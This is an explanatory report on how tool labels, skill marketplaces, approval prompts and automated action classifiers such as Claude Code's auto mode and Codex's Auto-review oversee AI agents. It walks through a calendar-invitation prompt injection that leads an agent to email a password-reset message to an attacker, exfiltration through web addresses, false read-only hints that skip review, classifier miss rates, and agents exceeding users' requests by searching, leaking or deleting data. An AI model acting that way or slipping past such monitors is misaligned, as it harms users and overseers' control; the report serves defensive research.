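| Visual Studio | Lists pre-approved tools |
| Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK | None, according to documentation from May 2026 |

In GitHub's example, an image-conversion skill needs only one script but pre-approves "shell", which covers every terminal command. GitHub warns users to pre-approve "shell" only after reviewing the skill and its scripts, and only if they fully trust the source. Microsoft describes the pre-approval field similarly for Visual Studio. Anthropic told developers using the Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents, to approve tools in their own code instead.

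A developer can use an MCP hint to avoid approval prompts for a destructive tool only by describing the tool falsely. A skill's author can avoid them by listing the tool in allowed-tools, without making any claim about whether it is safe. Chrome's store reviews an extension more closely if it requests broad access, whereas Claude Code grants a skill's request for such access when it loads the skill.

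### Anthropic's plugin directory

Anthropic applies its rules against inaccurate descriptions and hidden instructions to skills as well as connectors. It also prohibits skills from directing Claude to fetch instructions from an outside source, which would let the author change a skill's behaviour after review. But Anthropic requires read-only and destructive hints only for MCP servers.

Developers submit a plugin from a GitHub repository. Anthropic asks them whether the plugin reads or stores personal data, whether it sends data to undeclared services, how long it keeps data and whether it is for people under 18. The questions don't cover whether the plugin deletes or changes anything.

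Software then validates the newest version and scans it for security problems. The version can pass, fail or wait for a reviewer, who reads it and decides whether it can go live. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic can let a plugin's later versions, or even its first, go live without this step. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decides when a plugin can skip this step, or how closely reviewers examine versions that have already passed.

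An Anthropic FAQ describes the standard plugin review as basic and automated. Plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had an additional review for quality and safety, which is broader than the functional test for the Verified label on connectors. The directory also shows each plugin's install count, which measures its popularity but not what it can do. For example, Anthropic lists more than 1.1 million installations for a plugin that designs web pages.

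Anthropic controls updates to skills more tightly than updates to connectors, because a skill consists of files that Anthropic can copy and scan. In its community marketplace, Anthropic ties each listing to the exact version that passed. If the author of tidy-notes rewrote tidy.py, people installing the plugin would get the old script until the new version passed and went live. If a new version fails the security scan, later versions have to wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

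### OpenAI's plugin directory

According to OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors*, every skill in a plugin must pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours. Developers must upload a new package to make any change to a skill, but not to change an MCP server. OpenAI also refuses packages with lifecycle hooks, which run commands automatically at set points in a session.

In other respects, OpenAI asks for less when a plugin contains only skills. The developer doesn't have to supply the eight test cases or the video that it requires for an MCP server, so the review team has less to work with. The developer also doesn't have to set any hints. A notes company would have to set three hints on a delete_note tool, but none if it put the same deletion in tidy.py.

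OpenAI requires a subject category, such as Productivity, and has a field for "capabilities". In its sample plugin for notes, that field lists "Search notes" and "Read notes". These phrases describe behaviour, but the developer chooses the wording and can leave the list empty. OpenAI doesn't link either field to a closer review.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is an open registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Longform.social reported that Koi Security then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious.

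The malicious skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading, social media, YouTube and other subjects, so a registry that had audited only its finance category would have missed many of them. Their documentation presented malware as a prerequisite and persuaded people to install it. Because users installed it themselves, an approval prompt for the agent's tools might never have appeared, and an accurate hint on every tool would have made no difference.

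In response, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub first computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. Even a small edit changes the fingerprint, so ClawHub uploads any unmatched skill in full for a language model to analyse. According to The Decoder, the model checks what the skill does, including whether it downloads files, reads sensitive data or manipulates the agent.

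ClawHub automatically approves skills that the analysis finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", as TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reported.

The reports on ClawHub have since become more detailed, and some work much like behaviour labels. In November, OpenClaw showed a "Review" verdict for a plugin that monitors agents. According to the scan, the plugin was coherent but could continuously send prompts, conversation history and tool results to an outside service. The verdict therefore reflects what the plugin can do, even if its developer is honest.

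These scans also examine text. A report on ClawHub's *Copilot CLI*, a skill about using GitHub's coding agent, flagged examples that let the agent run unattended with every tool allowed but included no warning. It rated the missing warning as medium severity, with 87% confidence. A check of scripts alone would have missed this, because the risk came from commands in the text that readers were likely to copy.

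### How many skills have problems

Researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 for *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). After removing duplicates, mostly skills listed on both sites, they analysed 31,132. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of these had at least one vulnerability and that the researchers identified 14 vulnerability patterns. Skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability.

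| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two marketplaces | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | Critical flaws that exposed credentials | 7.1% |

Snyk, another security firm, reported the last result, which TechInformed also covers. The three shares measure different things. An author can create a vulnerability by accident, so the first row doesn't show that a quarter of skills are malicious.

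False alarms may also raise such figures. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that high rates from marketplace scanners could mean that many skills are malicious or that the scanners are often wrong. A follow-up to the first survey tested the behavior of 98,380 skills. *SkillProbe* reports that it confirmed two types of attacker, those who steal data and those who take control of the agent.

A marketplace can see whether a skill contains scripts without trusting its author, so it could use this to decide which skills to examine first. Reviewing the scripts may also take less work than their number suggests, because many are duplicates. *Agent Skills in the Wild* started with 54,980 scripts and kept 38,530 after excluding standard templates and unrelated files. Only 3,574 of those were distinct, so each appeared about eleven times on average. A reviewer who examined one copy could apply the result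 to the rest, but would still need to check the instructions around each copy.

Copying is common among attackers too. Unit 42, a security research group, found that one ClawHub publisher had put identical malicious content in most of its skills.

### Which labels bring in a person

Labels from scans have the clearest effect. None of these marketplaces has published a rule that sends a skill to a human reviewer based on what its author declares about its behaviour.

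| Label | What it describes | Who produces it | Published effect on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (OpenAI) | Subject | Developer | None |
| Install count (Anthropic) | Popularity | Anthropic | None |
| Capabilities (OpenAI) | Behaviour, in free text | Developer | None |
| allowed-tools | Tools that need no approval | Skill's author | Fewer prompts in some hosts |
| Anthropic Verified | Amount of review | Anthropic | Records a review that has already happened |
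| Scan result (Anthropic) | Signs of a problem | Software | Can send a version to a reviewer |
| Scan result (ClawHub) | Signs of harmful behaviour | Software | Can warn the user |

Anthropic's scans for companies on its Enterprise plan have a similar effect. They cover third-party skills and plugins that members upload, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. A skill that passes installs without a message. One with a warning stays behind a banner until the user acknowledges it, and one that fails stays blocked unless an owner or another authorised person allows it. That decision applies only to the scanned version. The scan result therefore determines whether a person gets involved, although a user can acknowledge the banner without opening the skill.

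The scan looks for skills built to misuse their access. Anthropic warns that the scan won't catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious. A non-malicious version of tidy-notes would probably pass the scan, and the user could still lose notes they wanted to keep.

Anthropic's scan also doesn't cover skills from a connected MCP server. VS Code asks the user before loading these skills, even if the user already trusts the server, according to Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills in VS Code*. The user can allow them once or always, so whether VS Code asks depends on the skill's source and the user's earlier choices, not on any label.

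Dify, a platform for building AI applications, asks plugin authors to declare a risk level. For medium and high risk, they must also document where data goes, which credentials the plugin uses and how it limits inputs. An author who understates the risk may avoid some of this paperwork, but Dify warns that a lower label doesn't reduce the scope of the review, and that choosing one wrongly only causes delays.

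## What a label on a single tool leaves out

A behaviour label covers everything a tool might do, and the developer usually writes it before an agent makes any calls. So even an accurate label can't show which file the agent will open, who will receive a message or what the agent read just before the call. Developers have proposed new MCP labels to fill some of these gaps, and two research groups have tested approval prompts that use more than the tool's name.

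### One tool, many possible calls

A tool called run_command could print a text file or erase a disk, depending on the command the model gives it. Its developer has to label it for the worst case, so a host that follows the label asks the user about both. After enough prompts for harmless commands, the user may click "Always allow" and stop seeing prompts for the dangerous ones too.

Anthropic's directory reduces this problem by requiring separate tools for reading and writing. But it accepts some tools that let the model compose its own query, if the description names the service's API or links to its documentation. The name or link gives Claude a reference for composing the query but doesn't limit what the query can do.

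Splitting tools doesn't help when two calls differ only in their target. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes an agent that looks for prices in a sales folder. The user permanently allows its file-search tool, and the agent later uses it to search the user's whole home directory without asking again. Both searches are read-only, so the read-only hint is correct each time. Claude Code lets users make such an approval apply only when they are working in one project, but this doesn't limit which files the tool can search.

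### The same message in two channels

The effect of a call also depends on its setting. In one of Li and colleagues' test tasks, an agent posts a summary of a team's work in the engineering Slack channel, as the user asked. It then posts internal figures in a channel that a client can read. Posting those figures in a private company channel might be routine, but here it is a leak. The tool's label is the same in either channel. The host may receive only the channel's name, so the server would need to supply information about who can read it.

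Sometimes the server doesn't have enough information either. In another task, the user asks the agent to email a project update to staff at a company called Acme. The agent also sends confidential revenue figures to two people outside Acme. The mail server receives their addresses but not the user's request, and another user might have a good reason to send the same figures to the same people. Only the host has the full conversation, so it has to check the call against the user's request.

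### Three tools that look acceptable alone

Suppose a user connects tools that read a calendar, search email and send email. The first two are read-only, and the third is probably non-destructive under MCP's definition. An attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its description. When the user asks what is on today, the attack could unfold like this:

1. The agent reads the calendar, including the attacker's text.
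2. It treats the text as an instruction and searches the user's email for a password-reset message.
3. It emails that message to the attacker.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, so an attacker who controls one piece of text may be able to direct the tools that provide these capabilities. Model Context Protocol reports that researchers demonstrated a similar attack with a calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

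All the labels in this example could be true. The risk comes from having the three tools in the same session. Users often combine tools from several developers who know nothing about one another's servers.

A prompt before the email is sent might stop the attack, if the user hasn't already allowed all sending and notices the strange address. If the agent can fetch web pages, there may be no prompt at all. Fetching a page is normally read-only, but the agent can put the private message in the web address it requests, and the attacker's site can record it. Every tool in the attack would then have an accurate read-only hint.

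### What new labels would let a host do

Developers propose changes to MCP in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. The table includes three SEPs and two other hints under discussion.

| Proposed label | What it would describe | What a host could do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Tool resolution (SEP-1862) | One call with its arguments | Skip the prompt for a harmless use of a general tool |
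| Trust and sensitivity (SEP-1913) | Data that a tool returns | Ask before private data goes to an outside service |
| Governance and user experience (SEP-1984) | More aspects of a tool | Unclear in an early draft |
| egressHint | Whether a tool can send data out | Ask before using it after the agent has read private data |
| reversibleHint | Whether the user can undo an effect | Prompt for permanent deletion but not for moving a note to a recycle bin |

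Under tool resolution, the host sends the server the intended arguments and gets back a label for that call. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a manage_files tool that needs a destructive hint because it can delete files. If a call only reads a file, the server can return a read-only hint instead. A Slack server could distinguish a private channel from one that a client can read in the same way.

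The tool's ordinary label still describes the worst case, so the main benefit is fewer prompts. But a dishonest server also gets another chance to remove a prompt with a false label. Anthropic's directory would still reject manage_files under its current rules because the tool mixes reading and writing.

The trust and sensitivity proposal is more useful against the calendar attack. It lets servers give results labels such as private, sensitive or from an outside source. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a true-or-false label would stay true once any result set it. The calendar server could mark the invitation as outside content, and the mail server could mark the search results as private. The host would then have a reason to stop the agent from sending them. This doesn't require trust in the attacker, who controls the invitation's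 text but not either server.

However, an ordinary mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. Once the agent had searched it, a host that strictly followed these rules would ask for approval before every outside message for the rest of the session. Users might respond by turning the prompts off.

The maintainers suggest testing each proposed label by asking what a host would do differently because of it. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, found it unclear from an early draft of the governance proposal "exactly how a client would behave differently when presented with these annotations". The test is a sensible minimum, but hosts may still ignore a label that passes it. The existing destructive hint passes easily, since a host can respond to it by showing a warning, yet most hosts behave the same with or without it.

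### Where the proposals stand

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed all three SEPs as drafts in April, when an interest group formed to discuss them. None was on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late October 2026.

The trust and sensitivity proposal now has a prototype, which kapil8811 submitted in April in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a sample medical clinic server whose eight tools carry the new labels, and software that applies a host's rules to those labels and passes them from one tool to the next.

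New tool hints seem unlikely to reach MCP before the release planned for September 2027. The MCP roadmap of 16 November schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 and doesn't list tool hints among its priorities. Proposals outside those priorities wait longer. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a working prototype, a sponsor and votes from more than half of the Core Maintainers. The interest group can recommend changes but can't sponsor them, so a working group or the Core Maintainers would have to take up each proposal. The vote would have to finish by about mid-January to make the March release.

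Developers can already put their own labels in a tool's metadata. This works when one company controls both the server and the host, but ordinary hosts won't recognise the labels.

### Would developers fill in more labels correctly?

Adding labels could make the existing problems worse. Many tools lack even the current hints, and companies disagree about what those hints mean. MCP also has annotations that describe the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, but most developers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers are considering dropping them.

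A longer list of labels can be easier to fill in if each label covers only one thing. The developer of a tool that searches a private mailbox may struggle with openWorldHint, which covers both where data comes from and where it goes. With a separate label for each, the developer could easily report that strangers can write text that appears in the results and that the tool doesn't send messages. *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, part of the documentation for the browser-automation library Puppeteer, already lists a separate hint for tools whose output may contain untrusted content.

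A server could also fill in some labels automatically. GitHub's server can check whether a repository is private, so its developers wouldn't have to guess in advance. A general rating of data sensitivity would be harder, because developers would probably disagree about it as they do about "destructive". Narrow, factual labels therefore look more promising than broad ratings of risk.

Users would also struggle with a prompt that displayed more labels, as many Android users did with lists of permissions. A host would have to turn the labels into a clear choice about the specific call.

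### Approvals with a boundary

Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that offers such choices without requiring better labels from developers. It sits between the host and its servers. For each call, a language model identifies where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does to it, such as reading or deleting. Fixed rules then compare these four properties with the user's earlier approvals, and ConLeash lets the call through only if all four fall within them.

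Suppose the user has permanently allowed the agent to search non-sensitive files in the sales folder and has banned it from sending secrets to outsiders.

| Next call | Result |
|---|---|
| Search another file in the sales folder | Runs |
| Search the whole home directory | Asks, because the location is broader |
| Read a project file that holds passwords | Asks, because the data is sensitive |
| Email a private key to an outsider | Blocked by the user's ban |

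Sixteen people completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt that had "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a limited "always allow" option in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited option in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompt. Their limited approvals let 41.9% of calls run without another prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

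These percentages measure which buttons people clicked, not how many harmful calls they stopped. When ConLeash asks about a call that exceeds someone's earlier limits, that person can still approve it. The setting was unusual because agents overstepped in four of the six tasks and a researcher moderated each session by video. Before the study, 13 of the 16 people had said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. They may have been more careful while someone was watching.

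Participants also wrote their own rules for three more tasks, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. ConLeash also lacks the vocabulary for some rules. For example, it couldn't enforce a rule against adding outsiders to calendar events because it couldn't distinguish internal from external email domains.

The researchers then replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while a permanent approval for the whole tool or server caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether each call is risky, caught six, though Anthropic didn't design it to track earlier approvals. The test favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary.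 Users might have allowed some of the 291, and being asked about almost six per session could become tiresome.

ConLeash is also slow without stored results. The language model takes an average of 4.69 seconds to classify each call, while checking the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds.

### Prompts that explain the consequence

ConLeash tracks sensitive data across calls, but its prompts focus mainly on the limits of an approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that explain how earlier steps affect the current one.

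In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the filename looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user little reason to refuse.

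The researchers' interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the earlier steps that produced the file. It also displays a statement above the buttons that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows, and the user can open the records behind that statement to check it.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

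| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

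Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last interface than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two interfaces.

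The extra information also leads people to refuse more legitimate requests and take longer to decide, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the consequence prompt would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take almost five more hours in total to decide. The prompt could be worthwhile before sending company accounts to an outsider, but not before adding a note. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also be less attentive than these volunteers were.

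The study assumed that the statement about the consequence was correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software behind the interface detected 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers stopped it from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it detected 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Its false alerts on 120 harmless cases rose from 5 to 15. A developer's label can't include that restriction, because each user sets it for a particular task.

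The monitor also needs a reliable record of how the agent produced each file. With some records missing, it caught 51 of those 80 violations. An MCP host can record the calls it forwards and the results it receives, but not how a remote server combined data to produce a result. The host's records might therefore show that report.csv came from an invoice server, but not whether the file contained totals or the original rows.

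## People and classifiers at the moment of approval

A destructive hint on delete_note can bring up a prompt, but the user may click "Allow" without reading it. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model, an action classifier, judge each proposed call in context and allow or block it instead. In 2026 Anthropic made this the default for many of its users and justified the change partly with data on how poorly people review prompts.

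### What people do with Claude Code's prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. But the 39% figure shows that Claude Code's users are willing to reject Claude's proposals when there is something to judge.

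The 97% also excludes calls for which users had already switched off the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

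### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier.

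| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of cases where the tester and the classifier disagreed, from which the two counts of agreement can be calculated.

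Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster.

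Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it chose both the test and what to publish. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Developers with their own work at risk might have read more carefully, although knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

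Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, with similar limits. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

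### Evidence from outside the company

Developers describe their habits more favourably than the experiment suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

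In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access. When asked about deleting files, 69.2% were less likely to give permission and 23.4% would never give it. This is roughly the distinction that MCP's read-only and destructive hints describe. But 67.3% were also less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and a developer's label can't show whether a request fits.

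These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, though self-reports were fairly accurate in the research on phone permission screens. People who say they read deletion requests closely could still miss a dangerous command that doesn't look like a deletion.

Approval prompts often fail because they lack the information people need. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

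Approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains, even though the request looks routine. A user who reads the prompt carefully still can't tell from it which files will change.

The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. Zhong and colleagues found that the limits of the host's own safeguards contributed to the problems in 218 reports and the model to those in 168. Many reports had several causes, and poor review was not the most common one.

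### People who refused more often

Human review did much better in a study of people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions the agent proposed, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

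| How the agent got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and the participant decided the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to approve every action refused the timesheet deletion in 22 of 34 cases, or 65%. That is almost five times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, so participants saw a questionable one every few prompts, and the session ended before they could get bored.

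Some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes either. Of the participants who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many people would welcome it.

Standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made people trust the remaining requests more, but Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison a little weaker.

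### The three tiers of auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and all Claude Code users could choose it from July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier doesn't judge every action. As Anthropic describes it, Claude Code sorts each one into three tiers:

1. Tools on a fixed list of safe tools run at once. They can't modify anything, and they include reading files, searching text and navigating code. Calls that the user's own narrow rules allow also run.
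2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A label still decides which tools the classifier skips, because the fixed list in effect marks each tool on it as read-only. But Anthropic wrote that list for Claude Code's built-in tools, much as Android's designers decide which permissions are dangerous, so a developer can't get a tool onto it by adding a hint. On this description, both list_notes and delete_note go to the classifier because they come from an outside server, even if delete_note's developer falsely labels it read-only.

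If the user has written a rule that permanently allows delete_note, neither a person nor the classifier still reviews the deletion. Claude Code ignores such a rule only if it is broad enough to run arbitrary code, like one that allows every Python command. Rules that deny a tool or always require the user's approval also take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

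The fixed list has a drawback, because reading isn't always harmless. Claude can open a file of passwords without a check, and the classifier can intervene only if Claude then tries to send the contents somewhere. Users can turn on a setting that makes Claude Code ask before reading outside its working folders, even in auto mode.

### What the classifier knows about a deletion

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted text in them. A separate check scans the results for planted text before Claude reads them.

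Suppose a user asks Claude to delete all notes about an old flat. The classifier receives that request and the identifier in each delete_note call, but not the note's title, so it can't determine whether the note is about the flat. It might allow the call because the user asked for notes to be deleted, or block it because the user didn't specify that note. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and auto mode blocks the deletion of branches on a shared server because the request was too vague.

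The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model processes the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% of harmless calls blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
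| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because people had caught at least some of them, the result doesn't show that the classifier does better than a careful person.

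These figures are for an early version of auto mode, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Willison noted at the launch in March. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks and found that it missed 12% before these changes and 7% after. The August article doesn't give a new result for the 52 real actions.

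In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user could have confirmed or refused with one click.

### Does a destructive tool still bring up a prompt?

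On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change therefore reaches many people who don't write code. Cowork, which uses the same kind of agent for office work, is available on the desktop, the web and phones, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

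The announcement of auto mode conflicts with Anthropic's rule that Claude always asks before it runs a connector's destructive tool. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the request for approval. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, Claude looks for another approach. The announcement doesn't mention an exception for connectors or their labels.

For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the actions that no mode approves automatically. Among them are:

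- tools for which the user has written an "ask" rule
- connector tools that an organisation has set to "ask", if that setting reaches the session
- MCP tools marked requiresUserInteraction
- commands that remove critical folders

A destructive hint isn't on the list. If the documentation is complete, a correctly labelled delete_note goes to the classifier in auto mode, and the user may never see a prompt. The most likely explanation is that the connector rule describes manual approval, which was the normal setting before auto mode. Anthropic may also make an undocumented exception for destructive connector tools in its other apps. Until Anthropic clarifies this, a developer can't assume that the hint will trigger human review before the deletion.

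At least in Claude Code, the requiresUserInteraction mark and an organisation's "ask" setting both require a person to approve the action, as the destructive hint might be expected to do. According to Hartherz's guide, however, Auto Mode allows tools set to "Needs approval". The guide may describe a different Claude app, or a session that the organisation's setting doesn't apply to.

Some other Claude products require the user's approval for particular actions. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic requires the user's permission in every mode for some sensitive steps, such as granting an authorisation. For Cowork, *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a set of third-party course notes, reports that the user must click "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes a file, even when all other approvals are skipped. Neither source describes such a requirement for notes that a connector deletes on someone else's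 server.

### Codex's automatic review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user before acting outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, based on OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have prompted a person but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

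The main difference from auto mode, for a tool's developer, is the role of MCP's hints.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewing model | Listed safe tools, edits in the project, calls that narrow rules allow | Actions that the sandbox or tool policy already allows |
| Effect of MCP hints | None described | Can decide whether a call needs review |
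| Tool results | The classifier doesn't receive them | The reviewer receives relevant ones |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Tool labels still affect which calls get reviewed when a model replaces the human reviewer, because OpenAI sends an MCP call to the model only if the call would otherwise have needed a person's approval. With Codex's default settings, a model reviews a call to delete_note if the tool has an accurate destructive hint, but the call gets no review if the tool has a false read-only hint.

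The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request. Anthropic's corresponding figure is 83%, but it comes from real actions, so comparing them doesn't show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model that deliberately hid its aims could make a harmful request look harmless.

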